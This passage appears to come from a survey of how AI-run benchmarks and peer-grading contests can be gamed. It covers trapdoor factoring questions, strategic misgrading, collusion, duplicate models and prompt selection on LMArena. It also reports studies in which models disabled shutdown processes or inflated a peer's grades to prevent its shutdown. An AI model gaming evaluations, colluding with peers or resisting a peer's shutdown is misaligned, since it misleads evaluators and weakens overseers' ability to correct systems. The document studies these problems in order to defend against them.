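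Knowledge of rivals' results can't explain the effect, because authors in the main game saw only their own questions and scores. The prompt also discouraged trapdoor questions. It said that a question authors answered correctly more than 80% of the time was probably too easy for their competitors as well, and advised them to aim for 60% to 80%. That is reasonable advice for an author who has to solve its own question like everyone else, but when an author has secret knowledge, the questions it answers almost perfectly may still be hard for others.

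### Whether tools helped authors in MathDuels

Xu and colleagues also let the authors run code in their test with the four strongest authors. The solvers' error rate barely changed, at 21.8% compared with 21.1% when only the solvers had code. Xu and colleagues conclude that authors can't use tools to inflate the difficulty of their problems.

The experiment shows only that access to code did not lead these four models, under these prompts, to write problems that more solvers got wrong. The prompts asked for difficult problems and described a competition, but the researchers did not train the models to win or suggest that they work backwards from a secret answer. A model that worked backwards could have written factoring problems that solvers got wrong close to 100% of the time.

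The reported figures also don't match. The paper lists 84 errors for the authors with code, which would be 19.4% of the 432 attempts in the other conditions, but the reported rate of 21.8% implies about 385 attempts. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion, since both rates are close to 21.1%.

### Developers with private benchmarks

Developers often have tests that outsiders have never seen. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues study what happens when a developer knows of important tasks that the evaluator doesn't. Their model has one evaluator and one developer. The developer chooses how to train its AI but doesn't write the test, and the developer's reward is the score the evaluator publishes.

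If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. Suppose mathematics, programming and medical advice matter equally, but the evaluator has tests only for the first two. A developer who knows this will neglect medical advice. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from an unpublished list, the developer has to guess what might be on it. A developer who thinks medical advice is as likely to be on the list as the other two will train for all three, even though the evaluator cannot test medical advice.

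This protection weakens with repetition, because each round reveals some of the list. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the developer's choice can fall short of the best one for society:

4B × m / (m + F)

Here m is the number of tasks revealed so far, F is the number of possible tasks, and B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. The shortfall cannot exceed B, so the formula provides no protection once m reaches a third of F. With 400 possible tasks, that takes 17 rounds at eight tasks per round, or 134 rounds at one. But a score based on one task has about 2.8 times the standard error of a score based on eight.

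The researchers also ran a simulation based on questions from MMLU-Pro, in which developers divided a fixed budget among eight skills and the evaluator initially had tasks covering only four. Without new kinds of task, the developers' choices moved further from the social optimum over 200 rounds, and moved faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps in its list, their choices moved away from the optimum at first and then back toward it. No developer trained a real model in this study, so it shows how the incentives could work but not how strongly companies respond to them.

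In Truong and colleagues' model, a developer's private knowledge benefits society if secrecy encourages the developer to train for more tasks. But the same knowledge can do harm in a contest where models write the questions. A developer with private benchmarks knows where its model has improved and where its rivals probably haven't, and its model can set questions in those areas. The model may be better there, but the ranking would exaggerate how much better it is overall.

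### Solving the question again without notes

The simplest defense against trapdoor questions is to make the author answer its question again in a new session, with only the text that solvers will see. An author that had multiplied two secret primes would have to factor the product, and would fail.

This check doesn't detect knowledge that training has put into the model. A memorized hash would pass, and so would questions and answers that the developer had prepared. The developer could even train its model to reuse one secret prime, so that the new session only had to divide by it. Rivals who kept earlier questions could soon defeat this trick, because Euclid's algorithm quickly finds the common factor of two numbers. Given 8,051 and 8,383, for example, it finds 83.

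The check also removes some good questions. If a model can solve its own hard problem in 60% of new attempts, requiring success on the first one rejects the problem 40% of the time. Allowing three attempts lowers this to 6.4% but can take up to three times as much compute. Other good problems may never pass, because people and models often write problems by starting from an elegant answer and working backwards. Such a problem may test insight even if its author could not have solved it without knowing the answer first.

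### Asking for a derivation

An organizer could also require the author to show how a solver could reach the answer from the question. An author who had only memorized a hash would have to write out all the steps that produce it, and one relying on a private fact would have to say where others could find it.

Factoring shows the limits of this remedy. An author who knows both primes can always write their product as a difference of two squares, using half their sum and half their difference. For 83 and 97, this gives 90² − 7² = 8,051, and hence (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A solver could easily have found this, because 90 is the first whole number whose square is greater than 8,051. With two random 309-digit primes, the author can present a correct derivation of the same form, but nobody could have found the two squares without already knowing the primes.

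An adjudicator can check each line by arithmetic, but to reject the derivation, they would have to decide that no solver could reasonably have thought of the key step. People may be unable to judge difficulty this way for the hardest questions. A strict adjudicator would also reject some brilliant solutions, since an original idea can look as arbitrary as one that came from knowing the answer in advance.

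### Discounting questions that nobody else solves

Another remedy is to give authors no credit for a question unless at least one rival solves it. The factoring question then gets no credit, but neither does the best question by an author far better than its rivals.

Suppose one author uses superior ability to write twelve questions that defeat every rival, and another writes twelve factoring questions after choosing the factors. In both cases, the author's answers are correct and everyone else's are wrong, so any rule based only on who answered correctly must treat the two authors alike.

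The rule also discourages strong authors from writing their hardest questions. Suppose the credit for a question is the share of rivals that fail, or zero if all of them fail. If each of n rivals independently fails with probability x, the expected credit is

x − xⁿ

With seven rivals, a question that each has a 50% chance of failing is worth 0.49. The value peaks at 0.62, when each has a 72% chance of failing. At 95%, the question is worth only 0.25 because all seven will fail it together about 70% of the time, so an author that could write such a hard question would earn more by writing an easier one.

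A partial discount would reduce both the penalty for strong authors and the protection against secrets. An organizer could instead postpone the credit until a later model solves the question. A genuine problem that is slightly too hard for current models could then earn credit later, while a 617-digit factoring question might never earn any. But the organizer would have to publish provisional rankings, and the author might be obsolete before it received its credit.

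### Capping the credit for each question

A cap on difficulty limits how much one question can add to the author's rating. In the MathDuels example, five factoring problems with a difficulty of 2800 raised the author's rating by about 249 points. With difficulty capped at 2000, they would have raised it by about 115.

This helps when an author writes a few trapdoor questions, but not when all of its questions are trapdoors. An author with thirty trapdoor questions would be rated 2000, well above the contest's best author, Gemini-3.1-Pro-high, at 1624. Lowering the cap to 1600 would prevent that, but it would also hide real differences between the strongest authors, the ones it is most important for MathDuels to distinguish.

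LivingArena reduces credit for repeated successes in the same subject, which has a similar effect on an author that relies on one trick. The author can avoid this by using the trick in several subjects.

### Sealing the answers

An organizer could have each author submit a sealed answer before any solver begins, as Zambelli sealed the problems in 1535. This would prevent the author from seeing the solvers' answers first and then choosing whichever reading of the question makes them wrong.

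The author can commit to its answer without a trusted notary. It publishes a hash of the answer combined with secret random text, then reveals the answer and the text after the solvers have finished. Anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the answer hasn't changed. Without the random text, a solver could hash likely answers until one matched.

Sealing takes almost no effort, but it only prevents authors from changing their answers, so it makes no difference when the question asks for the smaller prime factor of a number, which can't change. Sealing also conflicts with the order used in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, where rivals examine the author's answer before they attempt the question. That order is safe if each model attempts the question in a new session with no memory of the answer. Competitors that kept their memory would have to solve first and criticize afterwards, so the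 organizer would pay for attempts at questions that later proved faulty.

### Drawing the topic at random

A question-writer that can't choose its topic has fewer chances to use a fact only it knows or a rival's known weakness. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking and MathDuels both assign the areas of mathematics that question-writers must cover. Drawing a smaller set of topics at the last moment would make it harder for developers to prepare. The main drawback is that a question-writer may draw a subject it can't write a good question about, so its rating would depend partly on luck.

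Random topics are a weak defense against factoring, because an author can disguise a factoring question to fit the topic. Suppose N is the product of two secret primes. In combinatorics, the author could ask for the smallest number of equal rows that N chairs can form, with more than one row and more than one chair in each. The answer is the smaller prime. In algebra, it could get the same answer by asking for the size of the smallest subgroup with more than one element in a cyclic group of N elements.

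A fixed list of topics also gives developers time to prepare. If the list is public, a developer could prepare a trapdoor question for each topic, and the draw would only decide which one its model used. Truong and colleagues' results suggest that an organizer should keep the list private and keep adding to it, but then outsiders can't check whether the topics are fair.

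## How competing graders can rig the ranking

The biases that researchers have measured in peer grading, such as a preference for one's own answers, are mostly unintended. But a competitor can also gain by misgrading on purpose, because its grades help decide where its rivals finish.

### Marking down the nearest rival

Suppose four models each rank the other three, giving 2 points to the best, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. All four agree that A is the best, followed by B, C and D.

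| Grader | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Points for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | – | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If B instead gives C 2 points, D 1 and A 0, the totals for A, B, C and D become 4, 4, 3 and 1. B still has 4 points, but it now ties for first because A has lost two. Leaving out self-grades stops a model from raising its own total, but the model can still improve its rank by lowering a rival's total.

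Neither C nor D can improve its place if it is the only model misgrading. But suppose A and B both misgrade, each putting the other last and giving its 2 points to D, the model least likely to outrank it. A and D then tie for first with 4 points each, although all four models can correctly identify D as the worst.

The same thing can happen with marks out of ten. In Agents-as-Peers, eleven rivals grade each model's answers. A grader that gave its closest rival 1 instead of 8 on every answer would lower that rival's average by 0.64 points, about seven times as much as if it marked every rival one point too low. Using the median instead would limit the damage but not prevent it. If five graders give a rival 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, the median is 8, and changing one of the 8s to a 1 lowers it to 7.

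### Rules under which misgrading does not pay

A selection rule is impartial if no participant's ballot can change whether that participant is selected. *Sum of Us* (2009) is an early paper on impartial rules for groups that choose winners from their own members. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) points out that the usual method, selecting whoever has the highest total score, is not impartial. Many scientific conferences choose papers this way, and a participant who would otherwise miss out can gain by underrating those ahead.

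An impartial rule sometimes has to pick the model with less approval. Suppose two models each say whether they approve of the other, and a rule without randomness must pick one winner. Say it picks the first model when both approve. If the second model then withdraws its approval, the second is the only one with any approval left. But an impartial rule can't let a model's ballot affect whether that model wins, so the first model still wins.

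The partition method makes misgrading pointless in four steps:

1. The organizer divides the competitors into groups, for example at random.
2. The organizer fixes the number of winners from each group in advance.
3. Each model grades only the models outside its own group.
4. In each group, the models with the highest grades win.

A model's grades can change which models win in other groups, but those groups can't take a place from its own.

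### What the partition method costs

If the best models land in the same group, some of them lose their places to weaker models in other groups. Suppose an organizer wants the best two of four models, A, B, C and D, listed from best to worst. The organizer pairs them at random and takes the winner of each pair. One of the three possible pairings puts A with B, and the winners are then A and C. Even if everyone grades perfectly, the method therefore picks the right two models only two thirds of the time.

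Splitting the field at random causes more selection errors in small contests, because random halves of a large field are nearly equal in strength. If grading is perfect and half of the field is selected, an average of 17% of the places go to the wrong models when there are four competitors, 11% when there are twelve, and 4% when there are a hundred. Peer-grading contests between language models have typically had between six and fifteen competitors.

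Grading is also less accurate, because each model has fewer graders. Splitting twelve models into two halves leaves each model with six graders instead of eleven, which raises the standard error of its average by about 35% if the graders' mistakes are independent. More groups would give each model more graders, but would also fix the number of winners more rigidly.

One way to let the number of places per group vary comes from rules for dividing a sum of money, which inspired the design in *Strategyproof Peer Selection*. Under these rules, each participant reports how much every other participant should receive. If each model had to divide the same amount among models outside its group, the totals could decide how many places each group gets, and no model could change its own group's total. This needs at least three groups, because two groups of equal size would each receive everything the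 other gives out, so their totals would always be equal.

A leaderboard usually needs a single winner, which is harder to choose safely. The organizer could hold a final between two group winners and let the losers vote, but then a strong model would have a reason to help a weak opponent win the other group. A safe alternative is to pick half of the models at random as candidates and let the other half vote. Half the time, however, the best model will be a voter and cannot win. The second-best model may be nearly as good in a large field but much worse in a field of four.

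### Votes on other models

Public leaderboards show how much misgrading can change a ranking when many votes are available. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on about 100,000 stored human votes from LMArena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, covering 55 models. They did not try to change any live ranking.

LMArena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to Borda points. If every pair of models meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings rank the models by total wins, and Borda points also count how many rivals each model beats. The ratings therefore share a known weakness of Borda points, in that a vote between two models can change the position of a third. If A is just behind B, a vote for C over B lowers B's rating and may put A ahead.

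| Attack | What the attacker adds | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with the best vote calculated each time | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Voting by a simple rule | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Adding copies | Up to 10 copies of one model | 15 places |
| Choosing prompts | Up to 10,000 votes in one language | 15 places |
| Copies and prompts together | Both of the above | 45 places |

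The simple rule is to vote for the favored model whenever it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two models. It moved fifteen models into the top five, compared with eight for the more demanding method. Gaining two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a cluster of slightly higher-rated models were the easiest to move.

These attacks were large, since 10,000 votes is about 10% of the stored total. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so an attack on the same scale would take about 500,000.

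### Adding copies and choosing prompts

An attacker can also add a model that usually beats the rival but loses to the favored model. Suppose 40 voters prefer A to B and 60 prefer B to A, so B wins. A's developer then enters C, a slightly worse copy of A. The 40 voters now rank the models A, C, B, and the 60 rank them B, A, C. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A gets 140 points and B gets 120. A now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

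In the simulation, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model typically raised the favored model by one to seven places, though one model jumped from 19th to 4th. Fleisig and colleagues assumed that each copy performed exactly as well as the original. They also found that including or leaving out one family of models already on the leaderboard moved some unrelated models by up to four places, although random changes in the number of votes explained part of this.

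An attacker can raise a model's rank without voting dishonestly, by asking questions in an area where the model does well and voting for the better answer. When the researchers added votes on prompts in Hungarian, the early model Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. As few as 500 prompts could change a model's rank. The 45-place rise from combining copies with chosen prompts was exceptional, as only nine models gained more than ten places that way.

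### Defences for a public leaderboard

The simplest defence against copies is to stop anyone from submitting many similar models at once. A more general defence is to change how many points each rank earns. Kiribati has used ordinary Borda points in some elections, while Nauru gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Research cited by Fleisig and colleagues found that strategic voting and nomination seemed much less effective in Nauru.

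In the example with 40 and 60 voters, if A's developer added one copy, B would still win under Nauru's points, by 73.3 to 70. A second copy would produce a tie, and a third would put A ahead. Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea to Bradley–Terry ratings, with similarly mixed results. At their preferred setting, the largest rise from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

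The researchers suggest countering prompts chosen to favor a model by sorting all prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. Filtering out a sudden wave of Hungarian prompts would not be enough, because attackers could choose a less obvious category. Models still gained up to 14 places when the researchers sorted prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of language. An organizer can make strategic voting harder by requiring voters to log in, stopping them from viewing many answers without voting, and looking for voters whose choices always help the same model.

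### From human voters to model graders

The effect of copies comes from how the rating formula counts wins, so it applies whether people or models vote. Models can also choose prompts to their advantage when they write the questions, but giving each author an equal quota limits this. In Agents-as-Peers, which had such a quota, Margalit and colleagues found that models scored on average only 0.04 points higher on their own questions, though Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.41 points and Grok 4.1 Fast lost 0.47. Nobody had asked these models to write questions that favored them, so a model trained to do so might gain more.

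Strategic voting is in one respect easier in a peer-grading contest than on LMArena. An attacker on LMArena has to produce thousands of extra votes, while a competitor in a twelve-model contest supplies a twelfth of the grades by taking part. But most contests leave out self-grades, so a competitor can only misgrade its rivals, whereas the attackers in the simulation could also vote for the model they favored. The rises of 15 or 20 places are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a small peer-grading contest.

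A grader can selectively mark down its closest rival's answers only if it can recognize them. Hiding the models' names is weak protection, because an answer's text can often be traced to the model that wrote it. Fleisig and colleagues calculated the probability of an answer's words under each open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and attributed the answer to the model that gave it the highest probability. For six of seven such models, this method was right in more than 80% of tests, compared with 25% for guessing. A cruder comparison of texts was right about 40% to 50% of the time for three OpenAI models.

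Whether a model would use this opportunity depends on its training and instructions. Margalit and colleagues did not test deliberate misreporting. If a developer rewarded a grader for its own final rank during training, that would encourage it to mark down close rivals, even if nobody mentioned the tactic. Telling a grader without this training that it is competing might also lead it to mark down rivals, or might have no effect.

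An organizer could look for cheating by comparing each model's grades for its closest rivals with the other graders' grades for the same answers. Honest mistakes should help a grader's own ranking about as often as they hurt it, so errors that mostly help it would be suspicious. A model could avoid detection by misgrading only a few answers, but that might still be enough to change the ranking in a close contest.

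### Graders that help one another

Copies are more dangerous in peer grading than on a public leaderboard because each copy also grades. Suppose B's developer adds a slightly worse copy of B to a contest between A, B, C and D, and each model ranks its four rivals, giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. With honest grading, A would win with 12 points to B's 9. If B and its copy rank each other first and A last, B wins with 10 points and the copy gets 7. A, the best model, finishes third with 6, even though no model graded itself.

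This differs from the small family preference that may have affected League of LLMs, where nobody had trained the OpenAI models to help one another. A developer could deliberately make its models favor one another, or the models could learn to do so if the developer rewarded them in training for their joint results. Under the partition method, putting all of a developer's models in the same group prevents them from affecting one another's results. This works only if the organizer knows who made each model, so a developer could get around it by entering a copy under a false identity.

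Graders from different developers could agree to give each other's systems high scores. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) analyzes a version of this among human reviewers. Researchers who have never met agree on public social platforms to bid to review each other's conference papers and give them high scores. In a single round, the deal should fail because once a reviewer has a partner's paper, inflating its score takes effort and risks punishment, while the score of the reviewer's own paper depends on what the partner does.

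Repeated rounds can make it worthwhile for reviewers to keep a deal to trade inflated scores. Suppose an inflated score gives the author a benefit of 10 and the reviewer a loss of 2. A reviewer who breaks the deal avoids the loss of 2 now but gives up a net gain of 8 in every later round. In this simple version, the reviewer does better by keeping the deal if they value each round more than a fifth as much as the one before. Xing and Brian note that authors always see their own reviews, so they can tell whether an assigned partner kept a promise. Random assignment weakens the arrangement because an author can't distinguish a partner who never bid from one who bid but was not assigned the paper.

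The harm from collusion can be hard to see in overall results. In a simulated conference, colluders displaced 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002.

Leaderboards that repeat the same contest with the same developers create similar conditions. Publishing every grade would help outsiders find cheats, but it would also let colluders check that their partners had kept the deal. A model that inflates a partner's grade may end up ranked below that partner, a deterrent that conference authors mostly don't face.

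### False reports that agree with one another

Graders who coordinate false scores can also make a result look more certain than it is. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated this in CoEvalChain, a decentralized system where many evaluators run the same benchmark and report the scores. The evaluators are people or organizations rather than models grading each other, but both methods combine reports from participants who may coordinate. CoEvalChain discards reports unusually far from the median, then combines the rest.

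The researchers took 100 real scores for the model InternLM-3-8B on MMLU and replaced some of them with one inflated score. Replacing ten raised the combined result from 71.90 to 72.70, enough to pass Qwen2.5-7B, which had been only slightly ahead at 72.46.

When half of the reports were false, the filter kept all 50 false reports but only 10 of the 50 honest ones. The false reports were identical, which reduced the typical distance from the median and made most honest reports look like outliers. As the share of false reports grew, the result moved further from the original score, but its confidence interval narrowed. This kind of interval reflects how much the remaining reports differ from one another, so identical reports make it narrower.

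CoEvalChain's other safeguards do not solve the problem. Evaluators seal their reports before anyone reveals a score, which prevents copying but does not stop people from agreeing on a score beforehand. They must also deposit money to take part, which makes each false identity cost something, but ten identities were enough to reverse the order in this case. The system pays evaluators more for reports near the median, so once false reports control the median, the people who submitted them earn more than honest evaluators.

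The same weakness affects any method that uses agreement among graders to estimate which ones to trust, including some weighting methods used in peer grading. An organizer can guard against it by repeating a random sample of the tests or by mixing in answers whose quality is known. Both require some evidence that doesn't come from the participants.

### Leniency when a low score would harm a peer

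A grader may also misgrade when it has nothing to gain. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. The rates reached 99%, but they cover several behaviors, such as disabling the shutdown process, so they don't show how often models inflated scores.

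*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, describes the grading tasks. In one, a model summarizes a year of financial losses produced by another AI agent and grades it from A to C. The company's guidelines require a C, which would trigger the agent's shutdown. In another, the model scores 20 of the agent's outputs, which the researchers designed to fall below the pass mark.

The five models in the replication favored the other agent in their evaluations, especially when they had a record of good cooperation with it. With 50 trials per condition, the results support the direction of the effect but not its size. Gemini 3 Flash's result differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points. When the researchers tested four models with a human employee who would lose their job in place of the agent, they found no significant difference, so the leniency doesn't seem to come from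 a special loyalty to other AI systems.

Not every model behaves this way. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Their responses fell into three patterns: overriding the decision, refusing to take part and complying fully.

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mentioning a grade's consequences changes the grade. Three older open-weight models judged whether 1,520 answers were safe. The researchers then repeated the test with a short note saying that low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal, or high scores would lead to use by millions of people.

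The largest change Gupta and colleagues highlight came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful answers. It called 33.1% of them unsafe without the note about wider use and 23.3% with it. But on a second safety test, the same judge was 2.4 percentage points stricter on such answers with the note. They report average shifts toward leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two tests, but their detailed results give averages of only 0.3 to 2.6.

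Those results also fit poorly with the idea that the judges were sparing a peer. If they were, the threat of permanent removal should have had the largest effect, but on average it had a smaller effect than the threat of retraining. A search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words about the consequences found none. The judges may instead become a little more lenient when told that the scores matter.

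Leniency changes a ranking only if some competitors get more of it than others. For example, adding a point only to the averages of models that face removal could lift them past safer rivals. An organizer can reduce this risk by not telling graders what will happen to low scorers. That precaution would not help with a grader trained to win, because it benefits from a rival's low mark regardless of what it is told.

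## Essays, advice and forecasts in which no error can be shown

An organizer who suspects that graders are lenient or dishonest can re-mark some answers if someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. Often nobody can, because the competitors have written essays, given advice or forecast events decades away. Marro and colleagues say that their critique protocol works best where evidence can show that a wrong answer is wrong, and they mention two exceptions: subjective evaluation, and claims that something exists when nobody has produced it. If a competitor claims in an essay that a letter in some archive supports its reading of a treaty, no counterexample can refute the claim, because the letter might be in an archive nobody has searched.

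### Taste, time, cost and disputed standards

An output can be hard to check because its quality is a matter of taste, the outcome comes too late, checking it takes too many resources, or people disagree about the standard. The substitutes for a judge are a program, a narrow ruling on an alleged error, pooled grades and peer prediction. How well each one works depends on why the output is hard to check.

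Two readers can disagree about a poem without either being wrong. No program can compute the right verdict, and a critic can prove only incidental faults, such as a sonnet with thirteen lines. Pooled grades still work if the organizer wants to know what readers like, but the graders must share the intended readers' tastes, and models may not. Peer prediction, which scores each grader's rating by how well it predicts other graders' ratings, also works, but only as a way to reward graders for honesty. It doesn't suit scoring the poems themselves, because the top score would go to the poem that best predicted the others.

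The question behind a forecast for 2050 has a definite answer, so a program could score the forecast in 2050. Until then, a rival can prove some faults, such as contradictions. A forecast that gives a 20% chance of a major pandemic by 2040 but a 15% chance of one by 2050 contradicts itself, because any pandemic by 2040 is also a pandemic by 2050. But a forecaster can avoid contradictions and still be badly wrong. Pooled forecasts and peer prediction can score a forecast today, but only against what forecasters believe now.

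Other outputs could be checked, for example by repeating the experiments in a scientific paper or testing medical advice in a clinical trial, but doing this for every answer in a contest would be too expensive. Narrow rulings are most useful here, because the organizer pays to check only the disputed part. Fully checking a few answers helps to catch colluding graders and shows how far to trust pooled grades or peer prediction on the rest.

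Work is hardest to score when judges disagree about the standards. Two editors may agree on every fact about a paper, yet one rejects it because the idea isn't new and the other accepts it because the evidence is solid. A narrow ruling can establish faults that both would count, such as a miscalculated average, but no substitute for a trusted judge can determine which editor is right. Averaging grades hides this kind of disagreement, because a paper that gets a 9 from half the graders and a 3 from the other half has the same average as one that everyone gives a 6. Publishing a separate ranking for each standard would be more informative.

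### Agreement about things that do not exist

Pooled grades and peer prediction both treat agreement as a sign of quality, so it matters how often models agree for other reasons. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shared Imagination* with questions that have no true answer. They asked a model to invent a concept and write a hard multiple-choice question about it, with one of the four options marked as correct. One question asks which two particles take part in the nonexistent "Peterson interaction". A model then answered each question in a new session, with the options reordered.

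Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families each wrote 40 questions about invented concepts in each of 17 subjects, 8,840 in all. They wrote half of the questions directly and based the other half on a paragraph they had first written to explain the concept, which solvers never saw. Solvers chose the answer marked correct 54% of the time on the direct questions and 86% of the time on the paragraph-based ones, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures exclude refusals, which were common for some models. For example, Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the direct questions.

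Clues in the wording explain part of the agreement. The researchers themselves guessed the answers to 340 of the questions, and chose the marked answer on 35% of the direct questions and 55% of the others. In questions based on a paragraph, the marked answer was often the longest option. But the models did much better than the researchers, and Zhou and colleagues saw similar results when solvers answered without seeing any options. The models all date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on current ones.

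A rule based on agreement would give these answers high scores. If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions about real facts correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on about 81% of the questions. Solvers and authors agreed more often than that on questions written from a paragraph about an invented concept. The logarithmic rule scores an answer by how much more predictable it makes a peer's answer. If all options are equally likely, it would give the accurate models an average of 0.70 and the models that agree about invented concepts 0.83. Zhou and colleagues also ask whether one model can detect another's inventions if both would have invented the same thing.

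### Eight AI reviewers worth three people at most

Reviews of scientific papers are a more realistic test. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They compared the results with the recorded judgments of human reviewers.

Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But adding models helped much less than adding people. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

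Correlation alone can account for a loss of this size. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, their average score is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

reviewers whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth about 2.6. A hundred would be worth 3.3, which is about the most that any number could achieve.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human assessments. The researchers also had nine models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews and on 5.8% when given human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, highlighting missed weaknesses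 and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Competitors could exploit tendencies that AI reviewers share. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviewers agree too much, on the same paper and across papers, and that they can score a paper significantly higher after a model rewrites it.

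Models can make correlated errors and still reach different verdicts. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), four models reviewed 200 articles that leading journals had published in 2026. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. A model's harshness affects every paper in a similar way, so averaging can correct for it, but averaging can't reveal a flaw that all the models overlook.

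### AI reviews that beat expert ones

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve their work. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the experts' own instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews on a list of topics it had chosen for each paper before seeing the reviews.

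The AI reviews won by wide margins on every measure. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. An AI judge might simply prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington also tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, checked the claims in each review against the paper, and asked former journal editors to judge a sample of the pairs. The editors also preferred the AI reviews.

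### What the two peer-review studies measured

Both results can be true, because King and Worthington compared single reviews to see which was better, while Wei and colleagues measured how much a panel gains from having more AI reviewers. Eight copies of one excellent reviewer would win every comparison in the first study but count as only one reviewer in the second. The tasks also differed, since the Harvard service told its experts not to focus on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal, whereas conference reviewers have to score papers for acceptance.

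The studies also treat concerns raised only by an AI in opposite ways. According to Newsroom America, the conference study's main measure of missed weaknesses gives no credit for such concerns, so a model would gain nothing by finding a fatal flaw that every human overlooked. GPT-5.5, the judge in the Harvard study, could give full credit for that flaw, but it might also undervalue a human reviewer's concern that it would not have raised itself. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different model family than Claude to reduce this kind of risk, but this protects less than it seems to, because Wei and colleagues found correlated errors across families. The former editors' judgments are therefore the most valuable check in the Harvard study.

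Some differences between human and AI reviews may reflect different priorities. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), which covers 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, models more often criticized missing comparisons with earlier methods, while people more often raised how much computation a method needs. A panel of models that ignores computation would miss many of the weaknesses people raise, but whether this is an error depends on what the conference wants.

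A more direct measure of a review's quality is whether the paper improves when its author follows the advice. King and Worthington say they did not measure this.

### Splitting an output into checkable claims

An organizer can list what a good answer should contain instead of asking for an overall verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each criterion has a weight and a model decides whether the answer meets it. The score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose advice to a patient with chest pain gains 5 points for recommending urgent care and 3 for asking about medication, but loses 4 for suggesting an unnecessary drug. Advice that recommends urgent care and the drug but doesn't ask about medication scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

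Checking one criterion at a time takes more computation but is usually more accurate. When Zhang, Li and colleagues had judges assess all the criteria at once, the judges' accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. The smaller of the two judges also became more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those near the beginning and middle of the list.

Asking judges narrower questions does not make them independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 mistakes that an automatic judge called Decider Choice made with high confidence, on tasks that included grading essays. Three language models made the same mistakes in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected.

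Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Another automatic judge, Jev Choice, made 12 confident mistakes when grading the essays on criteria such as grammar and syntax. Each time it gave level 1 when the reference grade was higher, and in 10 of the 12 cases all five judges in the study gave level 1. But in three of the 12, one human rater had given level 1 and the other level 2, and the reference grade was 2 only because of a rounding rule. In those three cases the judges agreed with one of the two raters, so the reference grade is as doubtful as the judges' grades.

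Researchers can create a more reliable answer key by planting errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests whether AI reviewers find logical contradictions inserted into conference papers. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, and the four models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. These tests need no judge to decide whether the flaw is real. However, a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and a reviewer that finds it may still be unable to tell whether the paper is important.

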